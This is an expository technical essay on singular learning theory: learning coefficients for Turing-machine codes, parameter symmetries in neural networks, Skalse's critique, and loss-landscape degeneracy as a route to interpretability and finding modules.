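Murfet and Troiani work out one Hessian in full, for a machine called detectA⁽⁰⁾ that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The machine starts on the first symbol in the state *reject*. It stays in *reject* if it reads a B or a blank, moving right on a B and staying put on a blank. On an A it changes to *accept* and stops moving. The machine's table has six rows, one for each combination of three symbols and two states, and every row for *accept* leaves everything unchanged. Each row has two possible wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves, which makes 30 coordinates in total. Murfet and Troiani use six equally likely inputs (A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB) and run the machine for two steps.

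Of the 30 errors, 24 can't spoil the answer on any of these inputs if they occur once and nothing else goes wrong. The influence functions of the other six count the ways in which a single error leads to a wrong answer:

| Row (symbol, state) | Error | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | *accept* for *reject* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, reject | *reject* for *accept* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
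| A, accept | *reject* for *accept* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, reject | *accept* for *reject* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, reject | stay for right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, reject | left for right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third error affects only inputs that begin with A, and the other five affect only inputs that begin with B. The Hessian entries between the third error and the others are therefore zero, so the signature of control flow is present even in this small machine.

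Some of the numbers come from the way the universal machine searches the table. It compares the current symbol and state with every row, using a new copy for each comparison, and if several rows match, the last one counts. On BA, the simulated machine should move right in its first step and then read the A. If one copy of this move is "stay", one comparison uses B instead of A. If this happens in the comparison with the row for A and *reject*, no row matches and the machine remains in *reject*. If it happens in the comparison with the row for B and *reject*, the correct row matches first and writes *accept*, but the wrong row then also matches and overwrites it with *reject*. These are the two ways counted in the table. In the other comparisons, the mistake is harmless.

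The same procedure limits the harm from one error. If the universal machine misreads *accept* as *reject* in the first step on input A, the answer is still correct, because the mistake affects only one comparison in the next step. In that step, either two rows match and both write *accept*, or no row matches and the state remains *accept*. A permanent fault in this entry would make the machine write *reject* in both steps.

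The last two influence functions in the table are multiples of the second, so only four of the six are independent, and the Hessian has rank 4. Murfet and Troiani call it remarkable that H curves upwards in only four of 30 directions. Much of this flatness is due to the set-up. There are only six inputs, so the rank cannot exceed 6 and every correct machine would have at least 24 flat directions. The machine also runs for only two steps, so 16 of the 24 harmless errors cannot affect the final state. These are wrong symbols and wrong moves in rows that the machine cannot use before the second step, which is too late for a symbol or a move to change that state.

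The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are about 0.25, 1, 1.24 and 2.84. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the error of leaving *accept* while reading an A. Murfet and Troiani cite it as an example of geometry that matches structure, because a machine that has found an A in the first step must still be in *accept* after the second. Other entries also show such a match. Two directions are steeper than this one, and the steepest consists mainly of errors in the row for B and *reject*, which keeps the machine searching.

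If J is the set of the 24 individually harmless errors, C is 1 and the restricted LLC is at most 24/4 = 6. Some pairs of allowed errors make the output wrong. For example, on input A, the universal machine might mistake the symbol to be written for B, then misread *accept* as *reject* in the row for B and *accept*. But the bound of 6 is loose, because every combination of allowed errors that makes the output wrong includes a wrong state in the row for blank and *accept* or the row for B and *accept*. If the probabilities of these two errors are small, the other 22 probabilities can vary freely, so the restricted LLC is at most 1.

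Two more flat directions within the span of the six harmful errors come from trade-offs. On BA, "stay for right" has twice the influence of "*reject* for *accept*" in the row for A and *reject*, and neither error affects any other input. Increasing the probability of the first by δ and decreasing that of the second by 2δ would therefore leave the error probability unchanged to first order. The other trade-off is with "left for right", at a rate of one to one. Murfet and Troiani find these directions interesting because they connect two rows in a way that is not obvious from the program. But these directions, like all such trade-offs at a corner of the space of noisy codes, lead out of that space, so they add no volume to the region of good codes.

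### Two machines with the same answers

A direct test of structural Bayesianism would compare two machines that compute the same function. Murfet and Troiani consider a second machine for the same task, detectA⁽¹⁾, which earlier work found by sampling from a posterior over programs. It erases the symbols it reads and moves left once it has found an A. They compare the two machines for a single error, *reject* in place of *accept* in the row for A and *reject*. Both machines have the influence function (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), so if only this error can occur, the leading term of H is w²/6 and λ is 1/2 for both. Murfet and Troiani do not work out the other 29 directions for detectA⁽¹⁾, and none of their worked examples proves that two machines computing the same function have different LLCs.

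Simple volume bounds do not separate the two machines either, because they place the LLC, λ, between 3 and 4 for both. In each machine, six errors are harmful by themselves. The probability of each must be below a multiple of √ε for H to stay below ε, which gives λ ≥ 3. If eight errors are absent (a wrong state in any of the six rows and a wrong move in the row for B and *reject*), no combination of the remaining 22 can make the answer wrong on any of the six inputs, so λ ≤ 4.

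A small change to detectA⁽⁰⁾, however, does give a pair with different LLCs. The change replaces the new state *accept* with *reject* in the rows for blank and *accept* and for B and *accept*. The machine stops on an A as soon as it accepts, so without read errors it never uses these rows, and the altered machine takes the same steps as the original on every input. But writing B in place of the A it has found, or moving right when it should stay, is now harmful by itself. This brings the number of individually harmful errors to eight, which together contribute 4 to λ. Two other errors, writing a blank in place of the A and moving left when the machine should stay, make the answer wrong if they occur twice in the same run, and they contribute 1/4 each. So λ is at least 4.5 for the altered machine and at most 4 for the original. Once n is large enough for the exponents to apply, the posterior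 favours the original by a factor that grows at least as fast as √n, apart from logarithmic factors.

The weak form of structural Bayesianism therefore holds for Turing machine codes as well as artificial polynomials. But without errors, these two codes run the same computation step by step, so the difference in λ does not reflect a different algorithm in the ordinary sense. The unused rows could count as part of the program's structure, because they protect the original machine against errors, but one could also object that the posterior has distinguished two ways of writing the same algorithm. Answering this objection would require a pair of codes that take different steps, and a proof that the difference in λ comes from those steps. Waring developed methods for computing λ exactly from polynomial ideals, which might make such comparisons possible for small machines.

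### Dependence on the encoding

In an appendix of frequently asked questions, Murfet and Troiani respond to the objection that the geometry belongs to their construction more than to the program. They agree that it depends on the universal machine and on the use of linear logic to decide how uncertainty spreads through a computation. They add that encoding the machine's steps differently in that logic could also produce a different geometry. They say that linear logic isn't strictly necessary, because one could list the computation paths directly and derive the same results, but they consider that version shallower because it wouldn't explain where the paths come from. Their machine isn't fully universal, since each symbol and state of the simulated machine must fit on a single square of tape. It can still represent any finite collection of Turing machines, and its simple design makes calculations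 by hand possible.

The rates of exchange in the flat directions depend partly on how the universal machine searches the table. Suppose it stopped at the first matching row, so that later matches could not overwrite earlier ones. On BA, "stay for right" would then be harmful in one comparison instead of two, because the correct row comes before the wrong one. "Left for right" would be harmful in two comparisons instead of one, because the row for a blank comes first and nothing would correct it. The two rates would therefore be swapped, even though the simulated machine is the same. The three errors would still affect only BA, and there would still be two trade-offs among them.

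The paper's reply to the objection is modest: it claims to construct one structure-preserving map from programs to singularities, but does not claim that the map is unique. This is enough to show that such a correspondence can exist. It is not enough for inferring a program's organisation from measurements, which requires knowing which features would survive a different choice of map.

Murfet and Troiani also ask whether everything in the geometry is computationally meaningful. Formally, they can answer yes, at least for the features that H shares with the actual loss, because every Taylor coefficient of H comes from counts of error syndromes. But they suspect this answer is too strong and leave the question open. For example, the rates of exchange on BA have an exact computational interpretation, but they partly reflect the order in which the universal machine searches the table.

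## The view that symmetries are redundancy and only the function matters

The functional view extends the objection about the encoding of Turing machines to parameter space in general: the geometry belongs to the notation, and only the function that a network computes matters. The argument starts from the way a Bayesian predicts the output y for a new input x, which is to average over the posterior:

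p(y|x, data) = ∫ p(y|x, w) · posterior(w) dw.

The parameters w affect the prediction only through p(y|x, w), so two settings that compute the same function contribute the same prediction to the posterior average. One can therefore group the settings by function, add up the posterior mass in each group and discard the parameters. The resulting distribution over functions gives exactly the same predictions, which don't change if mass moves between settings that compute the same function.

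### Symmetries that all solutions share

A symmetry is a transformation of the parameters that leaves the computed function unchanged. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, together with their weights, is a symmetry. The S-shaped function tanh satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights is also a symmetry. A network with one hidden layer of 4 tanh units has 4! = 24 orderings and 2⁴ = 16 sign patterns. A generic solution, in which every unit contributes and no two units compute the same function up to sign, is therefore one of 24 × 16 = 384 equivalent copies.

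If the prior is the same for every copy, the copies together have 384 times the posterior mass of one. This adds log 384, about 5.95, to the log posterior mass, whatever the number of examples n. Each copy has the same λ, so there is no additional log n term. The constant also cancels when comparing two generic solutions, since both have 384 copies. A solution with one unit whose weights are all zero has only 192 copies, because reversing that unit's signs changes nothing, but the difference of log 2 does not grow with n either. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of copies for 128 tanh units as 1.31·10²⁵⁴, which still adds only a constant, about 585.

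ReLU units have a continuous symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the function the same. This gives one flat direction per unit, and each flat direction lowers λ by 1/2. For example, a network with one input, four ReLU units and one output has 13 parameters: four incoming weights, four biases, four outgoing weights and an added constant. Its generic solutions have λ = (13 − 4)/2 = 4.5. They all have the same four flat directions, so rescaling changes the log n term by the same amount for each and doesn't affect their relative posterior weight through that term.

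### Degeneracies that only some solutions have

The function computed by this network consists of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. Suppose that the inputs are spread over an interval and the true function has only three bends there, so that the network has a unit to spare. The spare unit can be harmless in several ways, with different consequences for λ:

| State of the fourth unit | λ |
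|---|---|
| It never switches on for any input in the interval | 3.5 |
| It duplicates another unit | about 3.83 |
| It switches on, but its outgoing weight is zero | 4 |

In the first case all three parameters of the spare unit are free. The other ten have three rescaling directions, which leaves seven that raise the loss, and λ = 7/2. In the last case the outgoing weight must stay near zero, which adds 1/2. A duplicated unit shares its bend with another unit, and the two can divide the change of slope between them in any proportion. If their bends move apart by a small distance δ around the right position, the function changes by an amount proportional to δ over a stretch of length δ. The average squared error then rises like δ³, which adds 1/3. (A cubic rise of this kind is not analytic, so Watanabe's theorem does not cover it, but the volumes follow from direct calculation.)

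All three settings give the same outputs on the data. At 10,000 examples, the volume near the first setting is about 100 times the volume near the last, ignoring constant factors. A function that needs all four bends has λ = 4.5.

In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet calls the symmetries that hold throughout parameter space "boring" and agrees that if there were no others, one could more or less divide them out. He finds the theory interesting because different kinds of solution have different kinds of degeneracy, for which "symmetry" is only a first approximation. Structural Bayesianism depends on these solution-specific degeneracies, so the 384 copies and the shared rescaling directions provide no evidence for it.

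The functional view can still account for the table. Adding up the mass for each function gives a preference for functions with fewer bends. Given that preference, predictions on the interval do not depend on what the spare unit is doing, but predictions outside it can. A unit that never switches on for the data may switch on for a larger input, whereas a unit with zero outgoing weight has no effect anywhere. Whether these two settings compute the same function therefore depends on which inputs count. If all possible inputs count, the posterior includes different functions that the data cannot distinguish, and it weights each by the volume of parameters around it.

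### Bayesian networks with the symmetries removed

For researchers who want accurate uncertainty estimates from neural networks, symmetries are mainly a computational problem. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard way to sample from a posterior, moves a chain through parameter space in random steps so that it visits regions in proportion to their posterior mass. Symmetries give each solution so many equivalent copies that a chain could not visit them all in practice.

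Wiese and colleagues prove that a sampler need not explore every symmetric copy of the posterior. If the prior is unchanged by permutations and sign flips, as a standard Gaussian is, one can divide parameter space into equivalent regions and compute all predictions from a single one. The chain need not stay in that region, since a sample from any copy gives the same prediction. The sampler does need to find every mode (a separate peak of the posterior) that computes a different function, so they run many short chains from independent starting points and keep one sample from each.

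They also derive a bound on the number of chains. For three modes that a chain reaches with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, it gives 1,274 chains for a 99 per cent chance of finding all three. The bound is very loose, since 56 independent chains would have more than a 99 per cent chance of finding the rarest mode. A larger problem is having to guess the number of modes and their probabilities beforehand.

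Wiese and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets with two tanh networks, one with a single layer of three units and one with three layers of 16. It predicted at least as well as a single long chain and an ensemble of ten trained networks in all but two of the 18 comparisons. For the larger network, whose solutions have about 2.58·10⁵⁴ copies each, the predictions on one dataset had settled by 1,274 samples. They also mapped the small network's samples into one region to remove the symmetries explicitly. This left a single mode on one dataset and three on another, where each mode represented a different hypothesis about the data.

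These results support the functional view's strongest claim, that predictions do not require the copies, but they do not remove the degeneracies that matter to structural Bayesianism. The division into regions leaves out settings that some symmetry maps to themselves, such as a network with two identical units, which stays the same when the two are swapped. Wiese and colleagues can neglect these settings in the integral because they typically have zero volume. But the exponent λ depends on the volume near these settings, and reducing 384 copies to one does not change λ.

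Rescaling is harder to factor out, because it changes the density that common priors assign to a network. A Gaussian prior corresponds to L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. If a ReLU unit has incoming weight 4 and outgoing weight 1, the sum of squares is 17. Halving the first weight and doubling the second reduces the sum to 8 and leaves the function unchanged. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, prove that exactly one rescaling of a network minimises this sum. They also trained small image classifiers of 392 parameters with the penalty, and none reached the minimum. Rescaling a network can therefore change its posterior density without changing its function.

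Laurent and colleagues also looked for functional collapse, where networks with different weights make nearly the same predictions. They independently trained 1,000 ResNet-18s, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. Every pair disagreed to a similar degree on test images, and they conclude that training two similar networks is extremely unlikely. They assume that the trained networks are samples from the posterior. If so, most of the posterior's complexity remains after the known symmetries are removed. Grouping large networks by exact function would also achieve little beyond removing those symmetries, since hardly any two networks compute the same function. A useful functional account would need a standard for when two functions are similar enough.

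Researchers also may not know all the symmetries. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), Zhao, Walters and Yu describe symmetries as common but often overlooked. They expect them to help with architecture design and faster optimisation, so they do not regard them only as a nuisance. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) develops a way to learn symmetries, including nonlinear ones, from a network itself. According to the paper, their existence and number remain open mathematical questions, and it is unknown whether symmetry in the data affects their number.

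### Tempering and what counts as an observable

Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, builds the functional view into the definition of an admissible quantity, which must have the same value for any two parameters that make the same predictions. For example, a mixture model can describe data as coming from two overlapping populations, represented by bell curves of equal weight centred at μ and −μ. Changing the sign of μ swaps the curves but leaves the predictions unchanged, so |μ| is admissible but μ is not. Reduced-rank regression predicts several outputs from several inputs through a matrix B = UVᵀ with few independent directions. Many pairs U and V give the same B, so the entries of U and V are inadmissible, but the singular values of B, which measure the strength of its independent directions, are admissible.

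Plummer then varies the inverse temperature β of the posterior and records how such quantities respond. The posterior average of any quantity f changes with β at a rate equal to the covariance of f with the log-likelihood, so it changes quickly only where f varies together with the quality of the fit. The experiments vary β over several orders of magnitude in a mixture, a reduced-rank regression and a network with ten hidden units, some of them redundant. As β increased, the second singular value in the regression fell towards zero, and the network used fewer effective units. In all three models, β times the variance of the tracked quantity peaked near the change, which Plummer interprets as a sign that the posterior is reorganising, much as a material does at a phase transition.

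In the mixture result, |μ| can show how far apart the two populations are. It cannot show the posterior settling on one of the two equivalent modes, as Plummer's paper describes, because |μ| has the same value at both. With a symmetric prior, the exact posterior also gives both modes equal mass at every β, so a sampler that stays at one has failed to cross to the other.

In the network, Plummer counts effective units as

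N = (Σ sⱼ)² / Σ sⱼ²,

where sⱼ is the size of unit j's incoming weight times the size of its outgoing weight. Permuting, flipping or rescaling units leaves N unchanged. But if one splits a single active unit into two identical ones, each with half the outgoing weight, N rises from 1 to 2 while the function stays the same. By Plummer's own definition, N is not admissible. The experiment with the most bearing on internal organisation therefore tracks something that the functional view excludes, and it is hard to see how one could count the units a network uses without looking at its parameters.

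The peaks are also weaker evidence of a sudden change than they appear. The factor β makes the plotted quantity small when β is small, so a peak only requires the variance to fall faster than 1/β later on. In a companion paper, *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, Plummer (2026) found that the fluctuation of the log-likelihood in a two-population mixture fell smoothly between β = 0.25 and β = 2, with no sign of a phase transition. The two papers do not contradict each other, because this result concerns a different quantity over a narrower range of β. Plummer calls the experiments with peaks illustrative.

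### Skalse's criticism and the replies

If only functions matter, the main task is to explain why networks learn good ones. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that SLT does not do this. A network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits usually classifies new digits well. But such a network can often fit random labels, so it could have fitted the training images with a function that fails on new ones. Skalse attributes its success to inductive bias, the tendency to favour some of the functions that fit over others. For a Bayesian learner, this bias depends on the prior over parameters and on the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting. Skalse objects that SLT abstracts away from both. SLT derives a preference for low λ, but whether low λ means a simple function depends on the map.

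The post illustrates this with a 15-parameter model that computes polynomials of degree four. Each coefficient is a product of its own parameters. Suppose the coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, that of x³ is a product of two, and so on up to five for the constant term. Skalse holds that x⁴ then has a lower λ than simpler polynomials that fit equally well, and that the learner therefore favours the more complicated polynomial.

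In this version, however, λ is 5/2 for every target polynomial, because each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 however many factors it has. Only the multiplicity m differs, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant 1. The volume of parameters whose polynomial lies within a mean squared distance ε of the target is therefore larger for x⁴, but only by a power of log(1/ε). The general point still holds, because in the example that Lau and colleagues constructed from the identity and a lookup table, λ itself differs, and in the wrong direction.

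Murfet replied that λ was meant only to measure complexity relative to a given model. He also distinguished two puzzles. The first is how models with far more parameters than they seem to need can generalise at all, given that BIC penalises every parameter. He thought that SLT came close to solving this, apart from doubts about infinite data, the variance condition and the difference between training and Bayesian inference. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. Murfet thought that SLT was far from answering this, and said he had met people who wrongly believed it already had. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet saw the theory's present value more in helping to understand phase transitions and emergent structure.

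*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects that λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map, so SLT does not ignore the last two. SLT also predicts that the average error of Bayesian prediction approaches λ/n when the model contains the truth. Both sides can be right, because SLT derives consequences from λ for a given map but has no general result about which maps give a low λ to the functions that occur in practice.

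Another reply to Skalse is that the polynomial model is unrepresentative because its symmetries are the same at every parameter setting, whereas networks also have local symmetries, which exist only at some settings. For example, if two neighbouring straight pieces of a ReLU network's function line up, the bend between them becomes invisible and can slide along the line without changing the function until it reaches the next bend. Simple functions should have more of this freedom. Skalse agrees that this is probably true of neural networks, and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity there, but points out that one can choose a parametrisation for which it is false. The reply's description of the polynomial model is also not quite accurate. Several flat directions cross where a product of parameters is zero, but not where it is nonzero, and these crossings produce the different multiplicities.

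Another reply is that spare hidden units bias a network toward simplicity. If a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four has additional flat directions at its best solutions, so it learns such data more easily than data that require all four units. Skalse asks whether this merely assumes that the network's bias matches the world. The answer in the discussion is that the argument does assume that small networks describe the world better than large ones.

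Skalse's own explanation is that the parameter-function map gives exponentially more volume to functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, and that training roughly resembles drawing at random from the parameters that fit. One commenter objects that the first part is not specific to neural networks. Given the map, a function that occupies a fraction 2^(−k) of parameter space can be specified in about k bits, so under any simple map a highly complex function can occupy only a tiny fraction. This is also true of polynomial fitting. Simple functions can occupy tiny fractions too, and the commenter thinks that neither Skalse nor SLT explains why so few of the useful ones do in neural networks.

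In the discussion *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error*, a commenter gives a functional reading of SLT, describing it as bookkeeping that converts a prior over parameters into a prior over hypotheses without showing that the resulting prior is a good one. Another commenter replies that everyone already knew about generic symmetries, and that the interesting part is the local singular structure and how it changes during training. The first commenter answers that the bookkeeping includes this, because regions of parameter space differ in how many equivalent settings they contain, "depending on the internal structure of the networks at that point".

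The two agree on the fact structural Bayesianism relies on, but disagree about whether it is more than a detail of the conversion. The same commenter notes that SLT does not determine which of the parameters left after training belong to the same hypothesis, since some may behave quite differently on new inputs. He suggests grouping parameters that produce the same hidden representations on the training data, not only the same outputs. That would give up the purely functional criterion, because hidden representations are part of how a network computes.

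## The view that curvature and flat directions are enough to find modules

Understanding what a trained network does requires dividing it into parts, and neither λ nor a list of symmetries shows how to divide it. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat degeneracy mainly as an obstacle to this work. Parameters that do not affect the output hide the ones that do, so a description that leaves out the free directions should be easier to understand. They take the learning coefficient from SLT, but most of their tools need only the first derivatives of the network's outputs, which determine the curvature of the loss.

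### A learning coefficient with a tolerance

The LLC is awkward for this purpose because it treats two settings of the weights as the same solution if they have the same average loss, even if they make different mistakes. It is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, which training rarely reaches. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's on the training inputs. The trained network is always a minimum of this loss, and any setting with zero behavioural loss gives the same outputs as the trained network on all those inputs.

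They also keep the tolerance above zero, because a trained network usually contains some noise that nobody wants to interpret. Their λ(ε) is the rate at which the volume V(ε) shrinks at a chosen tolerance ε, and twice this coefficient is the effective parameter count. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. λ(ε) is about 1/4 at tolerances well above 0.0001, where the quartic term dominates, and 1/2 at tolerances well below it. How to choose ε is an open problem. For several networks trained on one task from different random starts, they suggest setting ε to the typical difference between the networks.

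### Three sources of free directions

Let h be the vector of activations (unit outputs) in one layer, W the weight matrix that follows, and p = Wh the inputs to the next layer's units. The slope of an output f in a single weight is

∂f/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂f/∂pᵢ) · hⱼ,

and the Hessian of the behavioural loss is, up to a constant, the average over inputs of the products of such slopes. This has the same form as Murfet and Troiani's formula for Turing machines. A flat direction in the Hessian can come from either factor.

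The first source is linear dependence among activations. Suppose the second activation is twice the first on every training input, as in h = (1, 2) and h = (3, 6). One can then add any multiple of (2, −1) to either row of W without changing p. For example, with semicolons between rows,

W = [1 1; 0 1] and W′ = [3 0; 2 0]

both turn (1, 2) into (3, 2). Each dependence gives one free direction for every unit in the next layer, here two.

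W and W′ give the same output on the training inputs but differ on other inputs, such as h = (1, 0). Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, makes this less of a problem. The smallest first row that gives the right answer is (0.6, 1.2), and new variation along (2, −1) doesn't affect its output.

Dependence among the slopes ∂f/∂pᵢ, the Jacobian, is the second source. If the later layers use only the sum p₁ + p₂, one can move weight from one row to the other:

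W = [1 1; 0 1] and W′ = [1 2; 0 0]

give the same sum for every h. Here each dependence gives one flat direction for every unit in the earlier layer. These directions need not be truly free. Suppose the output is p₁ + p₂² and the second row of W is zero. Then p₂ is zero on all inputs, the slope in p₂ vanishes and the Hessian is flat along the whole second row. But a change of δ in one of those weights changes the output in proportion to δ² and the loss in proportion to δ⁴.

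The third source is ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same examples. Such synchronised units behave like a linear layer, so one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. Two units with inputs (2, 3) on one example and (−1, −4) on another, and outgoing weights (1, 1), contribute 5 and 0 to the next layer. Multiplying the incoming weights by C = [1 2; 0 1] and the outgoing weights by its inverse changes the inputs to (8, 3) and (−9, −4) and the outgoing weights to (1, −1), but the contributions are still 5 and 0. If a third example had switched on only the first unit, with inputs (2, −1), the same change would have turned the contribution from 2 into 0. A block of s synchronised units has up to s² free directions, of which s are the rescalings that every ReLU unit has. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions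 in a text, have similar freedom if two of them always attend to the same positions.

These sources explain part of the earlier table for a ReLU network with a spare unit. A unit that never switches on has zero activation, which frees its outgoing weight, and zero Jacobian, which frees its incoming weight and bias. Half the rank of the Hessian equals λ for this dead unit (3.5) and for the unit with zero outgoing weight (4). For the duplicated unit, half the rank is again 3.5, but λ is about 3.83. Curvature therefore does not distinguish a dead unit from a duplicate here, and in general half the rank is only a lower bound on λ.

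Bushnaq and colleagues prove that removing the first and third kinds of freedom makes a network sparser. For each free direction other than the rescalings, they can find a representation in which at least one more pair of variables in adjacent layers does not interact. For example, the two zeros in the matrix W′ = [3 0; 2 0] disconnect the second activation. The matrix [0 1.5; 0 1] would work equally well and disconnects the first activation instead. The theorem guarantees a certain number of missing connections but does not determine which of the possible representations matches the parts the network uses.

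### Do separate modules mean more free directions?

The argument about modules starts from the fact that free directions can interfere with one another. If the loss is w₁², then w₂ and w₃ can vary freely together, so their directions span a plane. If the loss is w₁²w₂², each weight can vary freely while the other is zero, but both cannot vary at once. Parameters in two modules that don't interact cannot interfere with each other in this way, so the modules' free directions add up. A link between the modules adds a constraint, because changes inside the first must also preserve the outputs that the second uses. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, networks with weakly interacting modules have a lower λ and therefore more posterior weight.

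A small model shows which other things have to be equal. Let the first module compute y₁ = a·b·x₁ and the second y₂ = c·x₂ + w·a·x₁, where w is the strength of a link through which the second module reads the first module's hidden value a·x₁. The inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, and the trained values of a, b and c are all 1. The behavioural loss is then

(ab − 1)² + (c − 1)² + (wa − w₀)²,

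where w₀ is the trained value of w. The coefficients are:

| | λ with w held fixed | λ with w free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| No link (w₀ = 0) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Link (w₀ = 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The argument works if w is fixed. Without a link, one can double a and halve b freely. With a link, changing a would also affect the second module, so this direction is no longer free. But if w can vary, one can freely double a and halve both b and w, and the linked network has the same λ as the unlinked one. Keeping a weight at zero to separate two modules constrains it as much as keeping it at one to connect them.

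Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their calculation holds the parameters between modules fixed, and they say they cannot confidently conclude that more modular networks have fewer effective parameters overall. They know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have an advantage. Judging by the model above, neither kind need have an advantage. Separation would lower λ only if something else, such as a sending activation that is always zero, meant that adding the missing links would not change the network's output. In a Turing machine's code, separate control paths produce zero blocks in the Hessian, but these do not lower λ either.

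A further difficulty is that the definition of a module relies on a choice of directions. Bushnaq and colleagues assign each direction in a layer's activations to one module and count the variables that carry influence between modules, but this count depends on which directions one chooses. For example, if one describes two separate modules by the sum and difference of their activations, every variable belongs to both.

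Real links also vary in strength. For a tolerance ε, they estimate that a link of weight w removes a share 1 − 2·log w/log ε of the freedom that a link of weight 1 would remove. With ε = 0.0001, a link of 0.1 counts as half a link and one of 0.01 as none, so two links of 0.1 remove as much freedom as a single link of 1. They therefore propose to look for modules by dividing the network so as to minimize the sum of log(w/√ε) over the links between parts. The formula assumes that links impose independent constraints of equal size, and they call it a rough approximation. It also fits poorly with their own λ(ε), the rate at which the volume shrinks. A quadratic constraint contributes its full 1/2 to that rate when w is well above √ε, and almost nothing when w is well below it. The logarithm instead measures the total volume that the link has removed by the time the tolerance reaches ε.

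### The interaction basis and its tests

Looking for modules first requires suitable directions in each layer, which the interaction basis aims to provide in two steps. The first rotates the activations into uncorrelated directions, drops those with no variance and rescales the rest to variance one. The second rotates again so that different directions have uncorrelated effects on the output, drops those with no effect and scales the others by the size of their effect. Suppose one activation varies a great deal but has no effect on later layers, while another varies little and determines the output. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variance alone, so it would put the first activation at the top, while the interaction basis would remove it.

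The basis stays the same, apart from reflections and ties, under any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates with the matching change in the weights. To derive the basis, Bushnaq and colleagues assume that activations and Jacobians are statistically independent and that the Hessian's eigenvectors mostly stay within single layers. They call both assumptions strong.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that measures effects on the next layer instead of the final output. They drew a graph of the interactions between directions, deleted the weakest connections until performance fell below a threshold, and searched for clusters in the remaining graph. They used PCA as the baseline.

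The first task was addition modulo 113. Small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) learn to do this with a known algorithm made of waves of a few frequencies. Across five networks, the middle layer had about 14 irrelevant directions in the PCA basis and three in the new one. In four of the five, the new basis isolated single frequencies no better than PCA. It needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the other layer in only three. The clusters matched the frequencies well in one network, but the researchers describe that network as cherry-picked and had tuned the clustering for it.

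The method did better on five small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures in ten classes. Interactions were sparser than with PCA in every layer of every network, and 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. A single direction per layer separated animals from vehicles. In the last layer, it ranked a random picture from one group above one from the other 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 94.6 per cent for the full network. Setting this direction to its average value for the true group raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This gives the network part of the answer, so one would expect accuracy to rise if the later layers use the direction. The animal-or-vehicle label accounts for 54 per cent of the direction's variance, and this result does not explain the rest.

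The method failed on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. The first four directions tracked position in the text, but PCA also found these, and other directions were hard to interpret in either basis. The researchers could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis did slightly better in some layers. The clustering found no evidence of modules. In the attention and MLP layers of a much smaller language model, interactions were consistently sparser in the new basis than with PCA, but the researchers did not think a gain of that size would change what one could learn about GPT-2.

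They suspect that this basis failed because it assumes a layer has at most as many features as dimensions. A layer with more features than dimensions is said to be in superposition. The hexagon network of Chen and colleagues is an example. It represents six inputs in a plane, so no choice of two axes gives each input its own direction. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this basis than against the argument about modules, which the experiment could not test without the right variables.

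### Decomposing the parameters

Successors to this work look for parts in parameter space instead of in each layer's activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write a network's parameter vector as a sum of components. As few components as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be simple, with few layers and low-rank matrices. One vector in parameter space can contain a fact that the network stores across several layers. Removing this vector should leave the output unchanged on inputs where the network does not use the fact.

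A direction can be flat on most inputs without being flat on average. Suppose a network relies on w₁ for half of its inputs and on w₂ for the other half, so that the average loss is ½w₁² + ½w₂². This expression has the same form in any rotated coordinates, so its curvature gives no reason to treat w₁ and w₂ as the parts. The losses on individual inputs do give a reason, because each is either w₁² or w₂² and depends on only one weight. Of the decomposition methods, the one in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) is closest to this idea. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), its method looks for sparsely active directions that reconstruct the gradients of individual samples, whereas the other methods reconstruct the weights.

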